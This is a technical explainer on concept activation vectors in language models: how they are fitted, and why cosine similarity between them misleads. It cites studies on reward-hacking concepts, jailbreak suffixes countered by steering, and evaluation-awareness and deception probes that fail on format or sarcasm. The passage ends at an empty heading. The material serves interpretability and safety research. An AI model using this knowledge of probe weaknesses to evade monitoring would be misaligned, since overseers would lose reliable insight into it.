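# Concept activation vectors in language models, and what the similarity between them can and cannot show

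## What is a concept activation vector?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, that corresponds to a concept people can name, such as stripes in images or toxicity in text. Researchers learn the direction from examples with and without the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers. Researchers have since used CAVs in large language models to detect a concept while the model runs, to push the output towards or away from it, and, more recently, to compare concepts by the angle between their vectors.

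### From text to activations

Before a language model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list for every token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. Some models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). An activation typically contains several thousand numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) examines, it contains 4,096.

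Today's large language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. The layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network works on each token by itself. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as a plain sum:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention's update + feed-forward update

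Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a final step converts it into a probability for every possible next token. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a "shared communication channel", because every component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. A direction found at one layer can therefore still mean something at another, but what the stream encodes changes with depth, so researchers usually learn a separate CAV for each layer they study.

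### Concepts as directions

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. There is little reason to expect each number in the residual stream to stand for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. If we applied an invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and reversed it in the weights that follow, the model would compute the same outputs, although every individual number in the embeddings would be different. It is therefore better to look for concepts in directions in the space than in individual numbers.

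The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction, and that the distance an activation extends along that direction represents how strongly the concept is present. An activation is then a weighted sum of concept directions. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis is false as a claim about all concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are represented linearly has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, so Lee and colleagues want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. The choice of concept made a large difference in one of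 their examples, a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time but could tell "my piece" from "your piece" 99% of the time.

*Superposition* is a way for a network to represent more concepts than its space has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds only 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, and a language model presumably deals with many more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use directions that are only close to perpendicular, because the possible number of these grows exponentially with the dimension. This causes interference, meaning that an activation that contains one concept also registers faintly on others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three directions in a plane, 120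 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a network that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the right answer. If all three are present equally, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if no concept were present. Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts occur together. Two directions can also overlap simply because the space has too few dimensions to keep them all perpendicular.

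### Definition and score

Kim and colleagues define a concept by examples. An analyst interested in stripes collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more. The CAV is the normal to that boundary, the arrow perpendicular to it, pointing to the side with the concept. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough. (Other ways of fitting the arrow exist, such as subtracting the average activation of one group from that of the other.)

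Kim and colleagues warn that the procedure returns a vector even for a randomly chosen set of images, so obtaining a CAV is not evidence that the network represents the concept. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, notes that the method assumes a flat boundary can separate the groups and that the examples of a concept are similar enough for one vector to capture most of what they share.

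In symbols, the classifier computes w · h + b. Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant; the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A positive result puts the activation on the concept's side. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, divide w by its own length to get a CAV of length 1, v = w / ‖w‖. The score of a new activation is its projection on that arrow:

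score(h) = v · h = (w · h) / ‖w‖

Suppose a toy network's activations have three numbers, and training gave w = (2, 1, 2) and b = −6. The length of w is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the CAV is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). A text with the activation (4, 1, 0) has w · h = 8 + 1 + 0 = 9 and a score of 3. A second text, with the activation (1, −1, 1), has w · h = 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 and a score of 1. The boundary is where w · h = 6, which is a score of 2, so the classifier classifies the first text as containing the concept and the second as not containing it. A logistic regression, the classifier that Zhang and colleagues use, also converts w · h + b into a probability that the text contains the concept, which is about 95% for the first text and 5% for the second.

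Moving an activation parallel to the boundary doesn't change its score. For example, (5, 1, −1) also scores 3, although two of its numbers differ from those of (4, 1, 0). In a space with thousands of dimensions, very different texts can have the same score.

### Cosine similarity

To compare two directions, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. Suppose a second concept in the toy network has the weights (2, −2, 1), also of length 3. Its dot product with (2, 1, 2) is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the cosine is 4/(3 × 3) = 4/9, or about 0.44, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 64 degrees.

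Whether a cosine of 0.44 is large depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions has a typical size of one over the square root of that number. In three dimensions that is 0.58, so 0.44 is unremarkable. In the two models that Gangloff (2026) studies most closely in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, which have several thousand dimensions, it is only about 0.017 and 0.014. The cosines between real CAVs vary much more than that. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 5,376 numbers per activation. The average cosine between pairs is 0.032, which is nearly perpendicular, but the standard deviation is 0.281, about twenty times what random directions would give. Chance doesn't explain that spread, and similarity between the concepts is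 only one possible explanation.

Kim and colleagues used cosine similarity to sort pictures by how well their activations line up with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

### From pictures to text

The method suited image classifiers because they work on pixels, which are far from the concepts people use to explain images. Saliency maps, the common tool at the time, highlight the pixels that mattered for one picture, but the user can't choose which concept they pick up. With a CAV, analysts could choose the concept themselves, for example by testing whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", and get one number for the whole class. Kim and colleagues obtained this number by checking whether a small step along the CAV raises the network's score for that class. They left text and other sequences to future work.

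For language models, the examples are texts, which can be chosen in many ways. Zhang and colleagues use about a hundred pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt leads the model towards a concept such as toxic writing and the other leads it away. Gangloff asked a language model to write up to 90 short texts for each mathematical concept without naming it, but 38% of the texts did name it. The Gemma vectors come from a single prompt per concept, "Tell me about" followed by the word, minus the average over 100 unrelated words. Zhang and colleagues sort their examples either by what the prompt contains or by what the model goes on to write, a choice that has no counterpart in image classification. A concept in the input need not be the same as a concept in the output.

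With text, one must also choose which token's activation to use. A picture gives one activation per layer, whereas a text of 200 words gives a couple of hundred or more. Gangloff uses the activation at the last token, which is a natural choice because attention in these models only reaches backwards, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. *Detecting the Disturbance* instead averages the activations over all tokens of the prompt.

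Language models differ from image classifiers most in their output. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, each with a score that an analyst can track. A language model produces a probability for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, picks one and repeats, and no single number in this process represents "the answer is toxic". Researchers therefore often test a CAV by adding it to the activations or subtracting it from them, which is called *steering*, and judging the resulting text.

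In the broad sense, a CAV is any direction learned from examples with and without a concept, whatever the fitting method. It has several other names. Many authors call it a "concept vector". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses both "concept vector" and "steering vector" for the same object, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds "semantic directions" and "linear probes" to these near-synonyms. "Feature vector" often means a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds directions without labelled examples. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) treats these and CAVs as the two main families of concept-based explanation. The name "steering vector" can mislead because it suggests that the direction that best detects a concept also makes the model write about it. Gangloff distinguishes the two as "reading vector" and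 "writing vector".

### Detection, use and similarity

People make three different claims on the strength of CAVs, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim about a CAV is that it *detects* its concept, meaning that activations of new texts with the concept score higher on it than activations of texts without it. If so, the activations contain information about the concept in a form that a linear classifier can use.

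Saying that the model *uses* what the CAV detects is a stronger claim. Lee and colleagues say the literature often confuses detection with use, and Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on six levels, put a successful probe near the bottom. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight language models yes-or-no questions about invented facts that contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear classifier on the activation at the last token of the prompt recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time in every model, but the models' own answers were right 35–52.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Showing that a model uses a direction requires changing the activation along that direction and observing the effect on the output.

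The remaining claim is that the *angle* between two CAVs shows how the model relates the two concepts. Kim and colleagues noticed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give CAVs that are "far from orthogonal", and they thought this natural. The expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the claims about detection and use. Two CAVs can each detect their concept perfectly and lie close together only because the texts used to compute them share a subject or a style. Many relations between concepts also go only one way. Every square is a rectangle, for example, but most rectangles are not squares. The cosine can't show this direction because it is the same in either order.

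*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) raises a more basic difficulty. It argues that training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary cosine over some other measure of similarity. A model computes its next-token probabilities by multiplying the final activation with a vector for each token. Stretching the space of token vectors and compensating in the space of activations leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes the angles between directions. This argument concerns the last layer, and Lee and colleagues caution against applying such results to the middle layers, where detection and steering tend to work best.

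## How is a concept activation vector learned from a contrast set?

The direction of a CAV can change with the choice of contrast set (the examples with and without the concept), layer, token position or fitting method.

### Writing the examples

Ideally, the two groups of a contrast set differ only in the concept. The simplest way to get close to this is to change a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 subjects per concept and writes a pair of short sentences for each, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, each pair repeats the same multiple-choice question with a different answer attached. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels whatever the two texts share.

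Such pairs differ in little besides the concept, but they cover few ways of expressing it. A vector learned from sentences that all end in "happy" or "sad" may reflect those two words more than the happiness in a letter that never mentions it. Longer texts cover more ways of expressing a concept, but they also introduce other differences, which the vector then mixes with the concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists differences in length, syntax, vocabulary overlap, answer format and task framing, and treats constructing contrasts as a central problem in steering. A common remedy is to have a language model write both texts from the same outline.

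### Choosing the negatives

The examples without the concept, called negatives, define the direction as much as the examples with it. Kim and colleagues used random images as negatives, and the equivalent for language models is random text. Random text is easy to get, but the vector then picks up everything that sets the concept's examples apart from ordinary text. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, also allows negatives that express the opposite of the concept. Similarly, Kim and colleagues described a "relative" CAV, which uses examples of similar concepts as negatives. For stripes, they trained the classifier to tell stripes from dots and meshes.

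One can also replace the negatives with an average over many concepts, like the 100-word average used for the Gemma vectors. This is convenient for concepts that have no opposite, such as Jupiter. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses such an average for "Jupiter" and other words, with baseline words that range from "gondola" to "knowledge". *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) subtracts the mean of all the class means in its dataset instead of the mean of one neutral class.

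The choice of which concept to subtract can greatly change the vector. Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers, one for how pleasant a feeling is and one for how energetic it is. Calm is at (1, −1), sadness at (−1, −1) and excitement at (1, 1). Calm minus sadness is (2, 0), a difference only in pleasantness, while calm minus excitement is (0, −2), a difference only in energy. Both are reasonable vectors for "calm", but they are perpendicular.

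Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, therefore define a direction by a concept and its named opposite. They criticise an earlier set of emotion vectors, each computed relative to the mean of all the other emotions. Most of those were negative, so the vector for calm largely followed the axis from bad to good feeling rather than the contrast between calm and anxious. Adding or removing emotions would also change the vector's meaning. The choice of baseline affects the cosines between vectors too. A named opposite has its own drawback, because a high score for calm against anxious may only mean that a text is unusually free of anxiety.

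### Choosing the layer and the token

Researchers often compare the vectors from different layers and keep the one that works best on texts they have set aside. In the three model families that Scherbakov and colleagues studied, the layers that best told such texts apart were 22 of 36, 14 of 32 and 22 of 42, all near the middle.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes several common methods. Contrastive activation addition takes the residual stream at the last token of each text, computes the difference between the two texts in each pair, and averages these differences over many pairs. Inference-time intervention uses individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. A third method computes the difference for each pair and takes the direction along which these differences vary most, their first principal component.

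A short prompt can end in the decisive word, but a long story has no single decisive token, so Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens after the first 50. They also found that in most layers of Qwen3-8B, punctuation carried the clearest signal, followed by function words such as "the" and then content words. This fits earlier findings that language models gather information about a passage at its commas and full stops.

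### Fitting the direction

The simplest method averages the activations in each group and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation of the examples with the concept, and μ₋ is the mean activation of those without it. This *difference-in-means vector* has no settings to tune.

Logistic regression looks for the weights w and the constant b that make the correct labels most probable. With tᵢ = +1 for an example with the concept and −1 for one without it, it minimises

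Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−tᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

An example far on the correct side of the boundary adds almost nothing to the sum, and an example on the wrong side adds more the further it is from the boundary. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ. A penalty or similar rule is needed to select one boundary, because an activation has thousands of numbers and a contrast set may have only a hundred texts. With so many more dimensions than examples, countless boundaries separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

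A support vector machine (SVM) also fits a flat boundary, but places it so that the gap to the nearest examples on either side is as wide as possible. Examples far from the boundary have no influence on it. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), the original CAV software uses an SVM by default.

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) finds the vector without training a classifier. It averages all the activations from both groups and takes the vector from this overall mean to the mean of the concept's examples. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so this vector has the same direction as the difference in means. In tests on image models, FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than an SVM and about as accurate. The speedup should matter less for language models, whose activations are usually much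 smaller than the 140,000 to 1.9 million numbers in those image models.

Researchers usually scale the fitted vector to length 1 so that scores and steering strengths are easier to compare. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) does this with the weights of its logistic classifier.

### Why the methods give different directions

The difference in means depends only on the two averages, while a classifier's weights also depend on how the activations scatter around those averages. The weights can therefore point in a quite different direction from the difference in means.

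Suppose activations have two numbers, and the concept raises the first by 2 and leaves the second alone. The difference in means is (2, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The within-class covariance matrix, which records this scatter, is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

If the scatter is normally distributed and the same in both groups, the best linear classifier has the weights

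w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses this formula in Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the difference in means and logistic regression. In the example, Σ⁻¹ is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so w points along (1, −0.8). The cosine between w and (2, 0) is 1/√1.64, or about 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees.

The second number alone can't be used to detect the concept, but when it is high, noise has probably made the first number high too. The classifier corrects for this by subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first. Along (1, 0), the group means are 2 apart with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and a boundary halfway between them misclassifies 16% of examples. Along (1, −0.8), the means are still 2 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.6 and the error falls to 5%.

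The classifier's direction is therefore better for detecting the concept, while the difference in means better describes what changes when the concept is present. Steering with the classifier's direction would also lower the second number, which the concept itself never does.

The effect on comparisons between concepts can be even larger. Suppose a second concept raises only the second number by 2, with the same scatter. Its difference in means is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the first concept's, so the two concepts look unrelated by this method. But its classifier points along (−0.8, 1), and the cosine between the two classifiers is −0.98, which makes the concepts look nearly opposite.

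Real activations can be less extreme than this. In the image models that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, FastCAV and SVM vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90.

### Pattern-based CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that classifier weights are the wrong choice for many uses of CAVs. They take over a distinction from brain imaging. A *filter* is a set of weights that extracts a signal from data, and a *pattern* is the form that the signal takes in the data. A classifier gives a filter, because it predicts the label t from the activation h. To get the pattern, they turn the regression around and predict the activation from the label:

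filter: t ≈ w · h + b

pattern: h ≈ t v + c

The best-fitting v is the covariance between the activation and the label, divided by the variance of the label. If the labels are 0 and 1 and a share p of the examples has the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) and the variance is p(1 − p). The quotient is μ₊ − μ₋, so for two groups the "pattern-based CAV" is the same as the difference in means. Pahde and colleagues add a reason to prefer it.

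Part of the reason is mathematical. If one number in the activation becomes 1,000 times larger, the corresponding entry of the pattern also becomes 1,000 times larger, as it should, but the corresponding weight in a logistic regression without a penalty becomes 1,000 times smaller. Pahde and colleagues also prove that correlated noise tilts the weights of logistic regressions and SVMs, as in the example above. Such noise leaves the pattern unchanged on average, but only if it is unrelated to the label. If the texts with the concept also tend to be longer, length becomes part of the difference in means.

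To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without an artificial concept, such as a timestamp on a photo of a skin lesion, and took the change in the activation as the concept's true direction. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were, although the SVM separated the two groups better. This evidence for the pattern is a little weaker than it seems, because the "true direction" is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept.

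A test of the vectors in use is more convincing. Pahde and colleagues trained image classifiers to use a timestamp as a shortcut, then trained these models further with a penalty for being sensitive to the CAV. If the CAV captures the shortcut, the penalty should make the model stop using the timestamp. On test images that all carried a timestamp, VGG16 was right 28% of the time before the correction. Its accuracy rose to 30–37% when the CAV was the weights of one of four kinds of classifier, and to 69% when it was the pattern. But the pattern's advantage nearly disappeared in a vision transformer, the closest of their models to a language model. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% with the pattern and to 72% with logistic regression.

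They tested no language models. They also recommend using classifier weights rather than patterns to decide whether a concept is present in a given example.

### How many examples are enough?

Only examples that weren't used to fit a CAV can show that it detects its concept, because some boundary will nearly always fit the training examples. Researchers also have to keep related texts together when they divide the data, or the test will be too easy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* does this by grouping texts by their opening words. Scoring above chance is often not enough either, because a classifier may be able to do that from surface features alone. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the covariance-corrected direction scored 0.97 at its best layer, but a classifier using only surface features of the prompts scored about 0.80.

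A CAV can pass such a test and still be a poor estimate of the direction, because different examples would have given a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a logistic-regression CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples used as negatives. They found similar behaviour for SVMs and differences in means, in both text and images.

Some methods produce much more consistent vectors than others. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept each concept's images fixed and drew new random images 30 times. The average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors was 0.60–0.83 for FastCAV and 0.22–0.45 for the SVM, depending on the model. Some of the SVM's variation came from randomness in its training procedure.

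*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. It divides the topics of a contrast set into halves, fits a vector to each half and compares the two. For English texts in a model called E2B, difference-in-means vectors at the last token agreed at 0.86 and logistic-regression weights at 0.52. With activations averaged over all tokens, the figures were 0.72 and 0.18. For Yoruba texts, neither method gave a reproducible direction at the last token (0.11 and −0.02). Logistic regression might do better with more tuning, since the comparison used one fixed penalty and layers that were not chosen to suit it.

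Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept, but they base this on accuracy. A stable direction can take more.

### A thousand concepts from synthetic stories

In the largest study of these questions in language models, Scherbakov and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety and alignment. The pairs range from compassion versus cruelty to "genuine goal pursuit" versus "reward hacking", which means collecting a reward without doing the task. The only human input for each pair was a one- or two-sentence description, which the researchers drafted with the help of language models.

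Two other language models then wrote stories for every pair in five languages and ten genres, including diaries, memos and fables. They invented a situation and then wrote two stories about it, one for each side of the pair, keeping everything else as similar as they could. This produced 1,000 stories per side for each pair, or 2,072,000 in total, for about $500. Scherbakov and colleagues ran the stories through six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

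They also tried five ways of presenting a story to the model, for example as plain text or as the model's own answer to a request. For any two formats, the average cosine between the resulting vectors was about 0.9 or higher. The vectors for concepts about how an answer is presented, such as verbosity, changed the most.

**Learning an accurate vector takes fewer stories than learning a stable one.** With eight stories per side, the median AUC on new stories was already 0.81–0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors learned from separate sets of this size had a median cosine of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUC was 0.985–0.997 and the cosine was 0.91–0.93. With 500 per side, the cosine was 0.994–0.995.

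A simple model of the noise explains most of this. A vector from a small sample is the true difference plus random error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of the error lies in directions that hardly affect which group scores higher, so the AUC falls only a little. The cosine falls much more, because the error makes each vector longer in a direction that the other vector doesn't share. If the squared length of the error is r times that of the true difference, the expected cosine between two independent vectors is about 1/(1 + r). A cosine of 0.43 gives r ≈ 1.3. With 16 times as many stories, r should be 16 times smaller, or about 0.083, which predicts a cosine of 0.92, in the middle of the range that Scherbakov and colleagues measured with 128 stories.

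The same error also lowers the cosine between vectors for different concepts. If two vectors for one concept have a cosine of only 0.43, then two concepts could be closely related even though their vectors, each estimated from eight stories per side, have a cosine of 0.3.

The pairs that needed the most stories were mostly those whose two sides use similar words, such as egoism and altruism or truthfulness and lying.

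Scherbakov and colleagues next left out one language, genre or story-writing model at a time, fitted the vector to the remaining stories and tested it on those left out. The median AUC was at least 0.993 in every case. But vectors fitted to stories from the two different writing models had a median cosine of about 0.87, an angle of roughly 30 degrees. Vectors can therefore detect a concept almost perfectly and still differ noticeably in direction, even when the stories were written from the same instructions.

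High AUCs on these stories are also easier to reach than they may seem, since a method that used only the words and two-word phrases in the English stories had a median AUC of 0.986. To test whether the vectors depended on a few telltale words, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten pairs, replaced the 60 most distinctive words of each with neutral ones such as "thing" and "place", and computed the vectors again in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosines of 0.94–0.98 with the originals. The lowest cosine was 0.78, for a pair called "utilitarian push". For most of the ten pairs, then, the vectors don't depend on a handful of words, but they may still depend on vocabulary more broadly.

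The vectors also detected their concepts in real text. Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages from the web. For each side of each pair, they kept the 128 texts with the strongest signals and asked another language model, gpt-oss-120b, whether the marked words expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model family, and about 99% had 16 or more. The judge confirmed around half of the candidates, which is a respectable rate given how rare some of the concepts are, but it covers only the highest-scoring texts. The search doesn't show how many examples the vectors missed, so there is no AUC for real text to compare with the figures for the stories.

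Scherbakov and colleagues tested steering on 1,035 of the pairs by adding the vector, or its negative, to the activations while a model answered 24 neutral prompts. The judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, its relevance to the prompt and its fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, or zero if any of them is zero. At the best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. For comparison, an answer rated 1, 1 and 2 would score 1.2.

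Strong steering made some answers very repetitive. At the highest strength, this happened to 47% of Qwen's answers when the researchers steered towards the second concept of a pair, and to 17% when they steered towards the first. For Gemma, the figures were 2% and 1%.

Scherbakov and colleagues also compared the vectors with random directions. They attacked the models with harmful requests followed by apparent gibberish that an algorithm had optimised to make the model comply, then steered the models with the five safety-related vectors that the attack had shifted most. On a scale from 0 to 1, this reduced the average harmfulness of Qwen's answers from 0.53 to 0.08, while steering with random directions reduced it only to 0.38. Llama's average fell from 0.34 to 0.20, against 0.33 with random directions. The attack had mostly failed on Gemma, and steering made little difference there.

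Scherbakov and colleagues also used the vectors to track models' activations during longer tasks. When they gave coding agents tests that no correct program could pass, the activations of all three models moved towards "fear" as the failures accumulated. They warn that a high score is evidence for a concept but not proof, since a nearby or correlated direction could produce the same score. They present the curves from the coding tasks as descriptive only, because they picked the layers and token positions that showed the clearest contrast between editing code and testing it.

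## Does the vector stand for the concept or for something that comes with it?

A classifier can use any difference between the two groups of a contrast set to tell them apart. A *confound* is a difference that accompanies the concept and that the CAV picks up, such as length, formality or subject.

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for honesty and collects stories about honest and dishonest characters. The honest stories are also calmer, because lies in fiction tend to end in quarrels. In a toy model with one number for honesty and one for calmness, let the honest stories average (1, 0.75) and the dishonest ones (−1, −0.75). The difference in means is (2, 1.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the honesty axis and 0.6 with the calmness axis. The vector will do well on new stories from the same collection, because honesty and calmness are correlated there too. But if stories are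 scored by their projection onto the vector, a very calm dishonest story at (−1, 2) scores (−2 + 3)/2.5 = 0.4, while a very agitated honest story at (1, −2) scores −0.4, so the dishonest story is rated as more honest.

The confound also distorts comparisons between vectors. If stories about patience are calmer than their counterparts by the same amount, the vectors for honesty and patience have a cosine of 0.36, even if the model represents the two concepts in perpendicular directions.

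### Confounds in language models

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers have looked for it by training linear probes to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, with the two groups matched in length. It labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chats as evaluation. Devbunova then had another model rewrite chat messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems, and the probe labelled 94.5% of these as evaluation. Rewriting the chats in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was reacting to the rigid format and not to formal language.

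Devbunova trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The false-alarm rate on the reformatted chats fell to 7.2%, and the new probe detected every test prompt in casual format, while the first had detected none. The activations therefore contain information beyond format, but that information need not be about evaluation. All the casual "test" prompts were opening lines from one dialogue dataset, and the probe may have learned to detect that dataset.

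A CAV can stay almost the same across new examples and still depend mostly on how the researcher worded the contrast. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six of announcing ordinary use, put identical tasks inside them, and computed a difference-in-means vector for each of the 36 pairs in ten small models. Two vectors from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while vectors from different pairs of wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The wording also affected conclusions about the models. In one family of four models, changing only the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation between model size and the evaluation score from +0.94 to −0.82.

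Deception probes have a similar problem. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, tested published probes on texts that look deceptive but aren't, such as sarcasm, answers in the persona of a medieval peasant, and translations of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds that some probes presented as deception detectors are trained on data that only teach them to detect false statements.

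A confound is easier to remove once someone has identified it. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector for writing in analogies. Strong steering with it made the models repeat the word "Imagine" over and over, because the output direction of that word made up about 10% of the vector's length in Gemma and 8% in Llama. If u is an unwanted direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

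v′ = v − (v · u)u

After the researchers had removed "Imagine" and a few other words in this way, the repetition stopped and the models still produced analogies.

### Differences between layers

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied how CAVs vary between layers, mix related concepts and depend on a concept's position. They worked with image classifiers, mainly ResNet-50, which was trained on photographs, and a smaller convolutional network trained on Elements, their dataset of artificial coloured shapes.

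Suppose that adding a vector u at one layer has exactly the same effect as adding v at a later one. If f is the computation between the two layers, then for every activation h

f(h + u) = f(h) + v

Differentiating both sides with respect to h gives f′(h + u) = f′(h), so the slope of f must repeat with every step of u. Nicolson and colleagues prove that f must be a linear function plus a periodic one with period u, which a trained network is very unlikely to compute. In their tests, the CAVs for a concept at two layers matched better than random vectors did, but never exactly. Optimising the second vector to match the first reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

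These differences can reverse a conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' test to measure the influence of concepts on classes. For the concept "cross" and the class "solid red squares", the influence was positive at one layer and negative at the next, although classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. In 23% of concept-class pairs in Elements and 14% in ResNet-50, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different result from the majority.

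The proof doesn't depend on the type of network, so it applies to language models. A vector added to the residual stream carries over to later layers, but it also changes the updates those layers make, by amounts that vary from text to text. A CAV from one layer can therefore only approximate the effect of a CAV from another.

### Concepts that occur together

To study related concepts, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were independent, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, only triangles could be red, and their cosine similarity was slightly positive. In the third, all triangles and no other shapes were red, and the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. Concepts that exclude each other often had CAVs with negative cosine similarity, so the vector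 for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

Nicolson and colleagues attribute the rising cosine to the association in the data, but their experiment can't separate the effect of what the network learned from the effect of what the contrast set contained. They drew the examples for each CAV from the same version of Elements as the training images. In the third version, pictures of red things and pictures of triangles are the same kind of picture, so the CAVs would be nearly identical whatever the network had learned.

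The overlap also affected their tests of what the network uses. In the second version, "red" appeared to influence the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading because the network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, whatever its colour. That accuracy isn't quite conclusive, because red did imply a triangle in that dataset and the network could have used it as extra evidence without making mistakes.

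Shared negatives can also make CAVs similar. Nicolson and colleagues learned CAVs for medical features in a network that diagnoses skin cancer, using images without the feature as negatives. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", and zero or less with those for all other concepts. This is probably because the two CAVs were trained with the same negatives, since the pattern disappeared when the negatives were random. CAVs learned from text could be similar for the same reason if they share a contrast set.

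*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites earlier work showing that steering models towards positive sentiment also makes them refuse fewer harmful requests.

### Position, and what carries over to text

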